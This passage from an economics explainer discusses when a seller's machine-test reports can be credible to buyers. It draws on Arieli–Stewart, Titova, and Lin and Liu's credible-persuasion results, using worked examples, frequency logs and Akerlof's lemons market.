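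| The same, but the buyer may disbelieve unexpected proof | Yes, in at least one equilibrium |
| Some sellers can't run any test, and the buyer can only buy or decline | No |

The last row comes from a second theorem of Arieli and Stewart. Commitment requires every sound machine to sell, but a seller who can't run the model has no report to show. If 5% of sellers can't run it, at most 28.5% of machines are both sound and sold. Since at least half of the machines sold must be sound, at most 57% of machines can be sold.

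Both papers assume that the sender learns about the state only through its tests, but the seller in the example already knows whether the machine is sound. This makes little difference to the strict-prompt plan in the buy-or-decline case, because a seller with a faulty machine would use up its runs anyway. Commitment may also be unnecessary if the seller can prove detailed facts about the machine. Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, shows that a sender who can prove such facts, and whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, gets the full commitment payoff in some equilibrium if the receiver has two actions and the state can take enough values. For instance, the seller could prove that wear is below a limit that all sound machines and 3/7 of faulty ones meet.

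Hidden runs still don't help the buyer, who gains nothing on average when the seller sells 60% of its machines. Dai and colleagues describe another equilibrium, in which the buyer gains 0.3. There, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller hasn't proved, so the seller reveals everything, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. This equilibrium exists if there is no upper limit on how many tests the seller might be able to run.

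### Checking only how often reports are favourable

A dealer who sells hundreds of machines leaves a record that someone selling one machine doesn't. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) study a receiver who can't see the rule a sender uses to turn facts into messages, but can see how often the sender sends each message. The sender can secretly change the rule only if those frequencies stay the same.

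An earlier version of their paper uses a used-car example with the same numbers as the machine example. Under the best rule with commitment, 60% of cars pass. A dealer who passed every car would immediately reveal that it had broken the rule. It could secretly fail a sound car and pass a faulty one in its place, but the number of sales would stay the same, so a dealer who cares only about sales would gain nothing.

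More generally, suppose the sender's payoff is v(θ) + w(a), where θ is the state and a is the receiver's action. The average payoff is then E[v(θ)] + E[w(a)]. The first term depends only on how common each state is, and the second only on how often the receiver takes each action, which the message frequencies determine. Reassigning messages to states while keeping those frequencies fixed changes neither term, so Lin and Liu conclude that every reporting rule is credible for such a sender.

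In principle, a complete log could therefore replace binding the inputs for this kind of dealer. The dealer could write any prompt and choose any documents, and buyers would check only that it had recommended 60% of its machines. But the log has to cover a fixed batch and list every machine in it, including those the dealer withdrew from sale after an unfavourable report. Without a fixed batch, the dealer could issue the favourable reports first, sell those machines and never report on the rest.

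The batch must also be large, because the number of sound machines in it varies by chance. Suppose the dealer promises a fixed number of recommendations and gives them to its sound machines first.

| Machines in the batch | Most recommendations that buyers will still follow | Share sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |

With ten machines and six recommendations, buyers would be 49.8% sure and would decline. A seller with one machine gets no help, since its only possible frequencies are 0% and 100%.

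The argument also depends on the dealer being indifferent, since it neither gains nor loses by recommending the wrong machines. If sorting the machines honestly takes any effort, a dealer who cares only about sales would rather recommend 60% of them at random, and buyers would then be back at 30%.

A small penalty would break the tie in the buyer's favour. If each sale of a faulty machine cost the dealer even 1% of its profit, the dealer would lose money by selling a faulty machine in place of a sound one. Lin and Liu show that the best rule under commitment is then credible, as in their example of a school that prefers to place its better students. Without the log, the penalty, like the warranty discussed earlier, would have to exceed the dealer's whole profit on a sale.

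### A seller who would rather keep sound machines

Many sellers could use a good machine themselves. A factory selling part of its fleet, for example, would rather sell its worst machines. In Lin and Liu's used-car example, the seller earns 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a sound car and 0 from keeping a faulty one.

If the seller follows the honest rule, it sells 60% of its cars, keeps only faulty ones and earns 1.2 per car on average. It could instead fail every sound car and pass 6/7 of the faulty ones, which make up 70% of its cars. It would still pass 60% of its cars, so the log would look exactly the same, but it would keep all the sound ones and earn 1.5 per car. Buyers can work out that every car sold this way would be faulty, so they ignore the reports and the seller sells nothing.

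The size of the incentive doesn't matter here. Even if keeping a sound car were worth only 0.01 more than keeping a faulty one, the seller would gain from each swap, and no amount of log data would restore the buyer's trust.

Letting the price vary doesn't solve the problem. Lin and Liu apply their method to George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad, so they offer too little for the good ones and sellers keep them. Suppose a sound machine is worth 8 to the seller and 10 to buyers, and a faulty one is worth 2 to the seller and 3 to buyers. With no information, buyers would pay at most 5.1 for an average machine. Owners of sound machines refuse that price, so only faulty ones sell, at 3. A seller who could commit to a labelling rule would label every machine honestly and sell them all, the sound ones at 10.

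Now suppose buyers can check only that 30% of the labels are "sound". A seller with one sound and one faulty machine earns 13 by labelling them honestly. If it swaps the labels, it sells the faulty one for 10 and keeps the sound one, worth 8, for a total of 18, so the labels can't be credible. Lin and Liu prove that in this kind of market, a seller whose buyers see only message frequencies can never do better than in the best outcome with no information. For such a seller, a log of reports can't replace control over the model's inputs.

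A log that also recorded whether each machine turned out to be sound would be harder to cheat. Under the honest rule, half of the recommended machines are sound, so five faulty ones in a row would occur by chance only 3% of the time, but after the swap this would happen every time. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a sender who faces a series of receivers and whose only source of credibility is a public record of past accuracy. A record of coarse summary statistics can support even the full commitment outcome, without punishments that lower payoffs along the way. But someone has to report the faults after each sale, and the first few buyers have no record to consult.
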